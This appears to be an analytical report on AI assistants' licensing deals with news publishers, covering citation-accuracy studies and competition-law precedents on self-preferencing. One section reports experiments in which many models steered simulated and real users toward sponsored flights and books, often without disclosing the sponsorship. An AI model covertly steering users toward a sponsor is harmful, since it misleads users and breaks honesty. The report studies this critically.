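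The Tow Center's test used ten excerpts per publisher, with one attempt at each, so it can't show whether deals improved accuracy on average. Also, few people paste a quotation into an assistant to find its source. The results are now out of date, because the companies have replaced most of the models involved and the Tow Center doesn't seem to have repeated the test.

Later studies have graded the answers themselves. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported a Forum AI study in which nearly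 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error.

Suzgun and colleagues' results look much better, with four of six models scoring above 90%, but they used multiple-choice questions about single facts. Neither study can show how a deal affects accuracy, because all of Suzgun and colleagues' questions came from the BBC and all of the EBU's participants were public broadcasters.

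### Whether users notice weaker sources

If users abandoned assistants that relied on poor sources, developers would lose money by favouring a partner's weaker page. The best evidence on this comes from AI Search Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two AI models, and can vote for the better one. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Kai-Cheng Yang analysed more than 24,000 of the site's conversations from March to May 2025, involving 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity.

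To study satisfaction, Yang used the 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Neither the quality rating nor the political leaning of the cited outlets had a statistically significant association with users' choices. Length did, and users tended to prefer the longer answer.

This weakens the market's check on harmful skew. If users don't notice a drop in quality, the developer loses little by using a worse page for its own commercial reasons. Arena users were unusually well placed to notice because they saw two answers side by side, whereas the Eastmoor resident sees only one and doesn't know what the *Courier*'s page would have added. Training a model on such votes would also make its answers longer before it improved its choice of sources.

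The result doesn't prove that users are indifferent to sources. High-quality outlets received between 89.7% and 96.2% of the news citations, depending on the developer, so users rarely had to choose between a good newspaper and a bad one. The ratings also apply to whole outlets, so a fresh article and a stale one in the same paper get the same rating. And people voted soon after reading, before they could have acted on the answer and found it wrong.

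People seem to care about sources when asked directly. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, describes a survey in which the cited news brands affected people's trust in AI answers. But trust in a brand does little to protect users from harmful skew when the favoured partner is a famous newspaper. The BBC has reported that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like its own, even if the answer is wrong. Yang mentions an experiment by Li and Aral in which adding citations increased trust whether or not they were valid or relevant.

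Few users check the answers they get. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Many people also knowingly accept some errors. In CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy* (2026), Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, says that people who get news from chatbots "know the answers they are getting are not perfect". Such users may tolerate an occasional error caused by a deal as they do other errors.

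### When the partner has a stake in the answer

Many buying guides earn their publisher an affiliate commission from a shop when a reader follows a link and buys something. Suppose the *Ledger* earns 10% ($20) on a $200 water filter and 4% ($4.80) on a $120 filter that works equally well. It then has a reason to recommend the more expensive one. This could affect many answers, since lists, guides and reviews made up more than half of the citations to licensed publishers in OtterlyAI and PressRanger's data.

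The US Federal Trade Commission regards a product ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but is secretly based on what sellers pay, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ads in AI Chatbots*. A buying guide can avoid this by disclosing its commissions at the top of the page, but an assistant that condenses the guide into one recommendation may leave the disclosure out.

The *Ledger* has an incentive to slant its guide with or without an AI deal. The deal adds to the harm only if it makes the assistant use that guide instead of a better one, such as one from a testing organisation that takes no commission.

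A model might not discount the slant, either. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that authoritative-sounding marketing language, including invented clinical evidence, shifted models' product recommendations by the equivalent of about 0.17 rating points. In head-to-head comparisons, this language reliably let a challenger beat the established brand. Affiliate guides that stress their experts' testing make a similar appeal to authority, though the experiment didn't use such guides.

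Publishers have a clear motive to slant affiliate guides, and that slant could plausibly reach an assistant's answers. This doesn't show that partners' guides mislead assistants' users. Publishers also have a reason to recommend good filters, because they want readers to come back. Researchers could compare the guides' rankings with commission rates and independent laboratory tests, then check whether assistants repeat any slant they find.

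Partners also report on the companies that pay them. News Corp earns money from OpenAI, so its executives have a reason to dislike damaging stories about OpenAI. But its reporters still have an incentive to publish them, since exposing a powerful company builds a journalist's reputation. The payment alone doesn't show which motive has more influence on coverage. A fair test would compare partners' coverage of OpenAI before and after they signed, using newspapers without deals as a control.

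Softer coverage could then affect ChatGPT's answers about OpenAI. If a user asks how OpenAI handles private chats, and ChatGPT relies mainly on partners, most of the reporting behind the answer comes from companies that OpenAI pays. The New York Times wouldn't be a neutral replacement, because it is suing OpenAI. A careful answer would use both the partners and the Times, and rely on documents where possible.

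OpenAI also has an interest in what ChatGPT tells users about its partners. Some users ask how reliable a newspaper is, and OpenAI would presumably prefer not to offend a newspaper whose contract is up for renewal. Similarly, a user might ask which reviews site to trust for plumbers, and OpenAI has a deal with Yelp that covers requests for quotes.

Here too, a motive doesn't prove bias. To test for it, researchers could ask ChatGPT and Claude the same questions about the same companies before and after OpenAI signs a deal. Claude is a useful comparison because Anthropic has only recently begun paying news publishers for licences.

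### Experiments in which models favour a sponsor

Several recent experiments tested how models behave when a company tells them to favour businesses that pay it. Wu and colleagues had 23 models act as booking assistants for a travel site. The instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritise certain airlines that paid the site commission. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored flight or a comparable one at just over half the price.

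Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poor (48.6%).

In another test, the customer had already chosen a different airline. Models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a fact-checker would have missed the bias. Telling models to serve only the customer helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 often still recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials.

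Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%, and for the OpenAI models it fell from 53.0% to zero. Asking for a table takes little effort, but a user has to think of it. It would also help less with news sources, since an assistant can't include a page it never retrieved.

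Both of those studies used simulated customers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 regular readers of e-books for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* and had each choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, while others talked to one of five AI models.

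| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

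The detection score is the average share of a participant's guesses about promoted books that were right. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Even when the chatbot was openly trying to persuade, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias. The labels did not reduce the chatbot's influence by a statistically significant amount.

Salvi and colleagues measured steering rather than harm. They chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the rest, as in the case where the *Ledger* and the *Courier* are equally useful. Participants in every group were about equally likely to keep their book rather than exchange it for a dollar. By contrast, the customers in Wu and colleagues' study paid nearly twice as much for a similar flight.

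Together, these experiments show that a developer could get many models to favour a sponsor with a sentence or two of instructions, and that most users probably wouldn't notice. Standard ability tests might not reveal the favouritism either. In an early experiment from 2024, prompting a model to include ads lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2% (*Ads that Talk Back* (2024)).

Although models in these experiments followed instructions to favour sponsors, the results don't show that content deals work this way or that OpenAI has given such instructions. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves, and the sponsors in the flight experiment paid for sales, whereas OpenAI pays its partners for content. The ChatGPT instructions that RESONEO published tell the model to order sources by how well they support a point, though OpenAI could still favour partners elsewhere in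 the system.

The closest parallel to a ranking bonus is the chatbot that showed sponsored books first. Its result did not differ significantly from the search page's. That finding may not carry over to an assistant that ranks news sources, because the participants could see the other books and choose one. With news, the model selects the sources, and the user may never see the pages it left out.

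### The case that deals improve answers

A defender of content deals can argue that favouring partners often helps users by improving answers. Finding the right page seems to be the main difficulty in answering news questions. In Suzgun and colleagues' study, 71.5% of errors occurred because the model found no adequate source or used one with different details. When it found the right source, it nearly always extracted the right answer. Turning off web search lowered accuracy on questions from the BBC's US and Canada service by 31 to 46 percentage points. A deal that delivers the original article within minutes therefore addresses the largest known cause of error.

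An assistant that can't access a publisher's work may use a worse source. In the Tow Center's 2024 test, ChatGPT couldn't read a New York Times feature about an endangered whale because the newspaper blocked its crawlers. It instead cited the website DMS Retail, which had plagiarised the entire article. A licence could have let ChatGPT direct users to the original and credit its author.

OpenAI's partners tend to be good sources. The AP, the Financial Times, Axios and Time received 29.8% of all news citations from OpenAI's models in Yang's data. The AP received 2.0% from Google's models and 0.9% from Perplexity's, and the other three were not among either company's 20 most cited news sources. Yang didn't examine whether deals caused this difference. If they did, they don't seem to have lowered source quality, since OpenAI's models had the highest share of citations to high-quality outlets.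 A rule that forced OpenAI to cite partners no more often than Google does could push ChatGPT towards weaker outlets.

This is a strong argument for paying for access, though access matters less when other outlets have the same facts. Claude, for example, answered most of the BBC questions correctly without citing the BBC. Suzgun and colleagues found that retrieval failed most often on very local details and on specific people and organisations. If that finding holds, developers could improve answers most by licensing papers like the *Courier*, but most of their deals are with large publishers whose stories are widely available elsewhere.

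The argument is much weaker as a defence of a ranking bonus. Suppose an assistant answers 850 of 1,000 news questions correctly without a deal, and the *Ledger*'s articles let it correct another 40, for a total of 890. If the developer also moves the *Ledger* up the rankings, and this makes ten answers wrong because the assistant relies on the *Ledger* instead of a better page, the total falls to 880. Users are better off than they were without the deal, but worse off than they would be with the articles and no bonus.

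The *Ledger* might refuse to sell its articles without the bonus, in which case users would be better off with it, getting 880 correct answers instead of 850. But publishers have accepted deals without any public promise of a higher ranking. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search, it said it would not favour its partners, and more publishers signed afterwards, including the Guardian and The Washington Post. If OpenAI has kept its word, publishers will sell access for money and attribution alone.

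OpenAI could measure both effects by having the assistant answer the same questions without partners' articles, with them, and with both the articles and any ranking bonus, then grading the answers. When a partner has a stake in the answer, the graders would need evidence from outside the partner's pages, such as laboratory tests of the water filters.

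## What the search self-preferencing cases established

Competition authorities have already investigated whether a company that answers people's questions lets its business interests affect what it shows them. Most of these cases concern self-preferencing, in which a platform gives its own service a higher ranking or more prominent display than rivals can get. These cases are the closest precedents for a dispute over content deals, even though AI developers don't own the publishers they pay.

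### Google Shopping: the box and the demotions

A comparison shopping service lists many shops' offers for a product but sells nothing itself. Google launched one, called Froogle, in the United States at the end of 2002 and brought it to parts of Europe about two years later. It did badly as a separate site. When the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, announced its decision against Google in June 2017, it quoted the words "Froogle simply doesn't work" from a 2006 internal Google document.

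Google then put the service's results on its main search page. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) describes how Google grouped these results in a box, added pictures, and in 2013 replaced them with a box that contained only advertisements. Rival services could appear only as plain blue links. Google's "adjustment" algorithms, including Panda, could push those links down the page, but Google didn't apply the algorithms to its own service.

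The Commission objected to Google treating results differently according to whose service they came from, not to the box or the algorithms as such. It found that combining the box and the algorithms in this way abused Google's dominant position in 13 European countries, beginning in Britain in January 2008.

The ranking evidence came from about 1.7 billion searches. The Commission reported in 2017 that even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on page four. The ten results on the first page received about 95% of all clicks on organic (unpaid) results, and the first result on page two received about 1%.

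People may click the top result because it is the best, so these figures alone don't show that position matters. The Commission also cited evidence that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. Chen and Koudas found a smaller effect when they reordered sources for ChatGPT's model.

Since the abuse began, visits to Google's service had risen 45-fold in Britain and 35-fold in Germany. Some rivals' traffic had dropped suddenly after Google demoted them, by 85% in one British case and by up to 92% in Germany. Google replied that shoppers might have come to prefer merchant platforms such as Amazon. That could explain a slow decline, but it is a weaker explanation for sudden drops that coincided with changes in Google's ranking.

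### The legal test and Google's experiments

Google argued that it had merely improved its results page, and that the Commission was forcing it to share a facility it had built. EU law imposes a duty to share only under strict conditions, which come from a 1998 case about newspaper delivery. The EU's General Court ruled in 2021 that those conditions didn't apply, because Google already let rivals into its results but treated them worse.

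The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in September 2024 but stressed that a dominant company doesn't break the law merely by treating its own products better than its competitors'. Google's conduct was unlawful because the unequal treatment took place in a market with three features. Comparison services needed Google's traffic, because more visitors attracted more shops and made the service more useful. Users concentrated on the first three to five results and tended to assume that the most visible were the most relevant. The diverted visits made up a large part of rivals' traffic, and rivals could not effectively replace them with visits from apps, advertising or other search engines.

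Google had submitted its own experiments, including an "ablation" test in which it removed the boxes and found that traffic to rivals hardly changed. The Court held that such studies were insufficient because Google had removed only one of the two practices.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would get 1,000 visits a day if Google used neither practice, 200 with the demotion alone, and 180 with both. Removing the box alone would raise the rival's traffic only from 180 to 200, but removing both practices would raise it to 1,000. Similarly, if OpenAI tested the effect of its deals by switching off a ranking bonus but left partners' direct feeds in place, it could find almost no effect even if the deals as a whole had a large one.

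The Commission could rely on observed changes in traffic, together with other evidence of their cause, and didn't have to build its own model of what would have happened without the abuse. It also didn't have to show that Google's conduct could drive out an equally efficient competitor, because that conduct had made it impossible to measure rivals' efficiency reliably.

The General Court annulled one part of the Commission's decision because it found no adequate proof that the practices could harm competition between general search engines. It still upheld the whole fine of €2.42 billion, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024).

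### Whether the remedy worked

The Commission ordered Google to treat rival comparison services the same as its own but let Google decide how. From 28 September 2017, Google auctioned places in the box, and rivals could bid for them. Google has said this approach worked and brought more than 800 comparison services billions of clicks.

A Swedish court disagreed in July 2026. PriceRunner, a comparison service now owned by the payments company Klarna, had sued for damages and argued that the abuse continued until the end of 2023. The Patent and Market Court's *Google is to pay damages to PriceRunner* (2026) reports that the court accepted this but awarded roughly €1.3 billion before interest, much less than PriceRunner wanted.

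Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?* sets out the court's reasons. The box was still, in substance, Google's own comparison service. Rivals that bought places in it acted as advertising agents for shops, and almost no one clicked the links that identified them. Google confirmed that it had not materially changed the demotion algorithms in response to the decision. Organic traffic to rivals stayed low after September 2017, while traffic through Google's box kept growing. The court relied on independent studies for these traffic findings because Google declined to produce its own figures.

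The European Commission told the court that it had never taken a position on whether Google had complied. So for almost nine years, Google could say it had fixed the problem, and no regulator confirmed or denied it. Google disagrees with the judgment and may appeal.

The auction would be a poor model for content deals. If a regulator told a developer to stop boosting its partners, the developer could respond by selling the boosted places to any publisher. The *Courier* would then have the same right to bid as the *Ledger*, but users would get sources chosen for how much the publishers could pay.

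### Why the US Federal Trade Commission closed its inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, investigated much the same conduct but reached the opposite result, voting unanimously on 3 January 2013 to close its investigation into search bias.

The Federal Trade Commission's staff had been less sure about search bias. In an August 2012 memo, part of which the Wall Street Journal obtained in 2015, they called it a close question and recommended against a complaint. They thought Google was trying to give users the best experience while also using tactics that harmed many specialised rivals. They did recommend suing Google for copying rivals' content, restricting advertisers, and signing exclusive agreements with websites.

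The memo also described how Google tested the demotion of comparison shopping sites. People Google employed to rate results disliked early versions because they often preferred the comparison sites to the shops that replaced them. Google then adjusted the experiment several times until the ratings improved. This sort of record would be most useful in a dispute about an AI assistant, because it shows what the company knew about quality before it changed the ranking.

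In its closing statement, the FTC concluded that Google could plausibly justify the changes as product improvements, even where they had hurt individual competitors. Google usually tested how its own specialised results affected search quality and moved them down when they made the page worse. Other search engines had adopted similar designs, which suggested that they had value apart from any harm to rivals. Click data also suggested that users liked the designs.

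Critics replied that "plausibly" was too weak a standard. A change can have a plausible benefit and still leave users worse off than a neutral version of the same design would. Google, for example, could have filled a box of pictures with the best results from any service.

In *Does Google Content Degrade Google Search?* (2015), Luca, Wu and colleagues showed people local search results with a box containing either Google's own content or the results that Google's organic ranking would have selected from the whole web. People were about 40% more likely to engage with the second version. The findings deserve some caution because Yelp, a Google rival that had complained to regulators, supported the study and employed some of the researchers. But the design is good, because the box stayed in the same place and only its content changed.

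The effect of position on clicks is also the main weakness of the FTC's click data. If moving a result from first place to third halves its clicks, many clicks on a box at the top of the page are evidence only of its position. The FTC's comparison with other search engines is harder to dismiss. It is like comparing how often ChatGPT and Gemini cite the Guardian.

The two authorities also applied different law, so their disagreement was not purely about facts. US courts give companies more freedom to redesign their products, whereas EU law places a "special responsibility" on dominant ones. The FTC did not approve of undisclosed paid placement, since its staff wrote to search companies later in 2013 about labelling paid results.

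In 2013, Google agreed to let websites keep their content out of its specialised services, such as local and shopping results, without disappearing from ordinary search. Publishers have since demanded the same choice for AI answers.

### Amazon's Buy Box commitments

The Amazon case is in some ways closer to content deals, because the preference extended to independent businesses that had a commercial relationship with the platform. When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, the Buy Box prominently shows one offer with a button to buy it, and most sales on Amazon's marketplaces are made this way. The European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's rules for choosing that offer unduly favoured its own retail business and the sellers that used its warehouses and delivery service.

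Amazon settled in December 2022 without a finding that it had broken the law. It committed to treat all sellers equally for five years when ranking offers for the Buy Box. It also agreed to show a second offer for seven years whenever one differed enough from the first in price or delivery, with the same information and the same way to buy.

Under a neutral rule of this kind, Amazon can still reward fast delivery, but it must give the same credit to a seller who delivers equally fast from their own warehouse. Applied to an assistant, the rule could allow a bonus for fresh, complete articles, but the *Courier* would have to get that bonus on the same terms as the *Ledger*. If only partners could send full articles, a neutrally worded rule would still favour them.

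The monitoring was also stronger than in Google Shopping. An independent trustee checks compliance and reports to the Commission. After rivals and consumer groups commented on Amazon's first proposal, Amazon made the second offer more prominent and agreed to a review if too few customers noticed it. If Amazon breaches its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover without first proving an abuse.

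There is little public evidence on whether customers have gained. It is also easier to write a neutral rule for the Buy Box than for news, because the sellers are offering the same product. If two sellers offer an identical kettle, a rule can rank them mostly on price and delivery time. Two articles about a bridge may differ in accuracy, detail and independence, and a developer could defend almost any ranking of them by citing one of these qualities.

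### The Digital Markets Act case against Google

The EU has since adopted a law that makes self-preferencing easier to prove. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", large companies whose platforms are important routes for businesses to reach customers. They must not rank their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. Britain is pursuing a related aim with a fair ranking requirement for Google.

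On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule in its search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google gave its shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence than similar services from other companies. The €890 million total includes a fine over its app store. Google had 60 days to comply and had already begun testing changes, some of which the Commission described as substantial progress.

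PPC Land, which analysed the 153-page decision, reports that the Commission could treat reduced prominence as a disadvantage in itself, without having to show any harm to users or competitors. This makes enforcement faster, but a breach of the DMA is therefore not evidence of harmful skew. The decision establishes unequal treatment, but not whether users got worse results when they searched for hotels or football scores.

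The Commission's reasoning about Google's sports box could matter for content deals. Google fills the box mostly with data licensed from a particular group of suppliers. Because this data doesn't come from searching the web at large, the Commission treated the box as a separate Google service that must not get better treatment than other sports sites. According to PPC Land, the same argument could apply to any feature built mainly on licensed feeds. If so, an AI answer that relied largely on partners' articles might count as Google's own service, even though Google owns none of the articles.

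The Commission also considered cases in which other companies must become Google's business partners to get equal prominence. It held that, without a justification, this is not equal treatment because it turns competitors into suppliers of Google's service. A publisher without a content deal might make a similar complaint, but the Commission was comparing outside companies with Google's own service, not one publisher with another.

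Google disputes the reading that all this depends on. It argues that search results can take any form, including direct answers, and that licensing data is one of several normal ways to gather them. The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's AI answers in search, and the Commission is still discussing with Google how the principles apply to them. PPC Land mentions a Frankfurt court that took a narrow view of what counts as a separate service.

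### The inquiry into AI Overviews

A second EU case deals with AI answers directly. On 9 December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation under ordinary competition law into how Google uses publishers' content for AI. It is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms by using articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying publishers appropriately or letting them refuse unless they give up search traffic. It is also examining whether Google's access to content, including YouTube videos, puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

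Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, describes a July questionnaire in which the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out and what would persuade them to. A publisher that opts out loses its place in the part of the page that people see first, so the opt-out may be of little practical use even if the publisher's other rankings are safe.

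The case grew when five French publishing and digital marketing associations announced a complaint on 29 October, three months after Google launched AI Overviews in France. They have not published the complaint, and their statement contains no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). It is therefore too early to judge their evidence.

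The inquiry, as announced, doesn't cover whether Google favours publishers it pays, but its outcome could still affect content deals. If publishers can't realistically keep their work out of Google's answers, Google has little need to buy licences, and the few publishers it does pay are likely to have something else to offer. A workable opt-out would give publishers more to sell, which could lead to more deals and so more opportunities for Google to favour its partners.

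### Why a partner is not the platform's own service

Google had a reason to send shoppers to its own service, since it earned money from the clicks. It could also use its power in search to strengthen its position in comparison shopping, a market where it was weak. Competition lawyers call this leveraging, and it was central to the case.

OpenAI doesn't own the *Ledger* and gains nothing directly when the paper takes readers from the *Courier*. It may have other motives to favor the *Ledger*, but they are weaker than an owner's and depend on contract terms that outsiders can't see. An authority therefore couldn't simply reuse the theory of harm from Google Shopping.

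The closer legal category is discrimination among trading partners. The EU treaty forbids a dominant company from applying "dissimilar conditions to equivalent transactions" if this puts some of its trading partners at a competitive disadvantage. The leading case is *MEO*, which the Court of Justice decided in April 2018.

MEO was a Portuguese pay-television company. It paid GDA, the organisation that manages performers' rights in Portugal, for the use of their work. GDA had no competitor there, and it charged MEO more than it charged NOS, a rival television company. MEO complained to the Portuguese competition authority, which dropped the matter. A Portuguese court then asked the Court of Justice what "competitive disadvantage" means.

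The Court answered that the difference between what two rivals pay must be capable of distorting competition between them, so paying more is not enough on its own. To decide, an authority has to consider all the circumstances, including the customers' bargaining power, the size and duration of the difference, and whether the dominant company had a strategy to exclude one of the customers. It need not prove an actual, measurable loss. MEO's fees seemed to be a small part of its costs. GDA had no television business of its own, so it had no apparent interest in pushing MEO out of the market.

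A publisher without a deal would find this test difficult to meet. OpenAI could argue that the transactions are not equivalent, because the *Ledger* supplies an archive and a live feed while the *Courier* only allows crawling. It might also deny that the *Courier* is a trading partner. The claim would be strongest if two publishers offered the same access and the assistant favoured only the one with a contract.

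The disadvantage would also have to be large enough to matter. A comparison site that got half its visitors from Google and lost 85% of them would lose 42.5% of all its visitors. If the *Courier* gets 2% of its readers from ChatGPT and partner preference halves that number, it loses 1% of its readers. The *Courier*'s case is probably more typical of publishers today, because few assistant sessions lead to a visit. A court might take a different view if citations became important for winning licences or subscribers.

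OpenAI could also say that, like GDA, it doesn't compete with its trading partners. This is less convincing than it sounds, because people read ChatGPT's answers instead of visiting news sites. But that rivalry gives OpenAI a reason to draw readers away from every publisher, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI would favour the *Ledger* over the *Courier*.

### Dominance at Google and at OpenAI

Both *Google Shopping* and *MEO* apply only to dominant companies. Google did not dispute its dominance in general search before the General Court. In July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion for another abuse of Google's position in search (*Google Android*, 2026). In the United States, a federal court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

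There is no comparable finding about OpenAI, and ChatGPT still handles far fewer searches than Google. EU regulators have so far treated AI assistants partly as challengers. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that chatbots are among the rivals entitled to Google's search data under the DMA. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act doesn't establish market power, because it depends on the number of users.

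Whether OpenAI is dominant depends largely on how an authority defines the market. If people regard ChatGPT and Google as alternatives for the same questions, OpenAI looks like a smaller competitor. If AI assistants form a market of their own, OpenAI might be dominant, though it would still compete with Gemini, Claude and others. Users' habits and saved memories could strengthen the case for dominance.

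The law is therefore hard to apply to AI content deals. Google's dominance is the easiest to prove, but relatively few of its AI deals with publishers are public. OpenAI's deals are better known, but an authority would first have to show that OpenAI is dominant. The inquiry into AI Overviews is easier because those answers appear inside a search engine that courts have already found to be dominant.

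### What kind of evidence would be needed

Rankings and traffic figures first drew attention to Google's conduct, but internal records explained it. Outsiders could see rival sites fall to page four, but could not easily tell whether Panda had demoted those sites for poor quality or whether Google's own service would have fallen too under the same algorithm. An authority investigating an assistant would want any rules that name particular publishers, the weights in the ranking system, and the results of quality tests before each change. Such records can also help a company's defense. The FTC found, for example, that Google sometimes demoted its own results.

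Companies need to keep these records, and authorities need the power to demand them. Google refused to give the Stockholm court its traffic figures but still lost, because independent studies existed. Assistants are harder to study, because no outside source records their citations as completely as web analytics companies record website visits.

Traffic data was persuasive in Google Shopping because investigators could match sudden drops to particular changes in the algorithm. For content deals, citations are a better measure than visits, since an assistant can rely heavily on a newspaper and send it hardly any readers. The Stockholm court found that it couldn't reliably reconstruct what would have happened over 15 years without the abuse, so it had to estimate the damages. Researchers who begin measuring before a deal starts would avoid much of that problem.

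The search cases are least helpful for judging whether users lost anything. The European Commission argued that Google's conduct could reduce innovation and keep people from the most relevant services, but it didn't need to show that shoppers had paid more. The FTC tried to measure how much users benefited, but it relied partly on clicks, which were inflated by where results appeared on the page. Users' votes on assistants' answers would be no more reliable. An authority could instead check the answers against facts that neither the developer nor the partner controls, such as the date the Eastmoor bridge actually reopened.

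## Rules against ranking by commercial relationship

The search cases ended years after Google had changed its results. Britain has since written a rule that applies in advance and forbids Google from ranking publishers by whether they have a contract with it. The rule doesn't cover ChatGPT. The EU now supervises ChatGPT closely, but under a law that requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks and doesn't ban ranking publishers this way.

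### What Britain's Fair Ranking requirement forbids

In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for how Google behaves there. The Fair Ranking requirement in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 17 June 2026 covers how Google ranks and presents organic results to people in the UK, on the ordinary results page and inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. It also applies to where Google places organic results relative to its AI answers and other features.

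Paragraph 4 requires "objective and non-discriminatory criteria" and bars Google from considering whether a publisher advertises with it, has "other commercial or contractual arrangements" with it, has opted out of its AI features, or has exercised legal rights against it. A separate clause requires Google to judge its own services by the same criteria as equivalent services from other companies.

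The clause on contractual arrangements, 4(a)(ii), matters most for content deals. If the *National Ledger* licensed its articles to Google, Google could not use the contract as a reason to move the paper's bridge story up in AI Mode or give it a larger link. It also could not move the story down to save a per-use fee, because the clause rules out considering the contract in either direction.

Three respondents to the consultation, including the Football Writers' Association, wanted the CMA to name AI licensing explicitly. The CMA replied in *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for its decision, that paragraph 4 already covers it. That seems right, since a licence is a contractual arrangement. The retailer Lovehoney asked for an explicit duty to apply the same criteria to different outside businesses, and the CMA gave the same answer. This second answer may matter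 more, because a content deal can lead Google to favour one outside publisher over another, which the clause on Google's own services doesn't address.

Google must also publish enough about its ranking that publishers can spot possible discrimination. It must give 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain.

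### Where the requirement stops

The requirement takes effect on 17 December 2026, six months after the notice, and can run until October 2030. It excludes "paid-for" results and content, which the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* equate with sponsored content. Licensed articles are therefore probably not exempt, even though Google pays for them.

For up to six months after launching a new feature, Google can treat its own services differently from others if it needs to find out where the feature belongs on the page. This exemption doesn't cover commercial ties, so Google can't use a trial period to favour publishers it pays. The requirement doesn't apply at all to pre-launch tests on a small share of UK traffic.

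The rule also doesn't cover the Gemini app. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 3 June 2026, which imposes a separate Publisher requirement, lists "Gemini AI Assistant" among the products Google offers outside general search. Google could therefore favour the Associated Press in the Gemini app without breaking the rule, which would stop it from doing so in AI Mode. Both notices define general search by reference to the CMA's designation of Google, "as revised from time to time", so the CMA could bring the app under the rule by revising the designation.

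Licensed feeds may be another gap. The requirement protects "organic search results", and Google could argue that an article it received directly from a partner isn't an organic result. The CMA's notes also allow Google to build some features, such as its flights module, entirely from its own inputs, as long as it ranks the module fairly against other results. Google might claim the same allowance for a box of licensed news. But the requirement expressly covers organic results inside AI answers, and a link to the *Ledger* there looks like an organic result regardless of how Google obtained the text.

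The *Eastmoor Courier* would have trouble complaining. Google must collect feedback on the harm its ranking changes do to markets, and pass it to the CMA if at least 50 publishers respond within 30 business days. But signing a content deal doesn't change Google's ranking criteria. The process also leaves out feedback that is only about one publisher's position relative to another's, which is what the *Courier* would want to raise. The *Courier* would have to go to the CMA, which has promised to gather publishers' views on Google's compliance.

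### Opt-outs without a duty to pay

The Publisher requirement took effect on 3 December 2026. It lets publishers keep pages that Google collects for search out of training and out of grounding, which is supplying pages to a model as the basis for a particular answer. The controls cover the Gemini app, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google must let publishers withhold whole sections of a site from grounding in search and, from 3 March 2027, single pages as well.

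The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) bars Google from getting around a publisher's opt-out by acquiring the pages elsewhere, although Google may use open-source datasets that contain them. It also bars Google from lowering a publisher's position in ordinary search results for opting out.

Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately in search AI features and give users a way to reach it. The CMA dropped a proposed reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google had objected that it is hard to tell which sources do and that it might have to show dozens.

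Publishers also get figures on how often Google's AI features show their pages and how often users click. Many publishers asked for separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA accepted combined ones. Even so, publishers could pool these figures to measure the effect of a deal with Google.

Google has no duty to pay publishers. Some respondents argued that publishers can't afford to leave AI Overviews and asked the CMA to speed up work on payment terms. The CMA expects the controls to strengthen publishers' bargaining position and says it will bring forward further measures "if needed".

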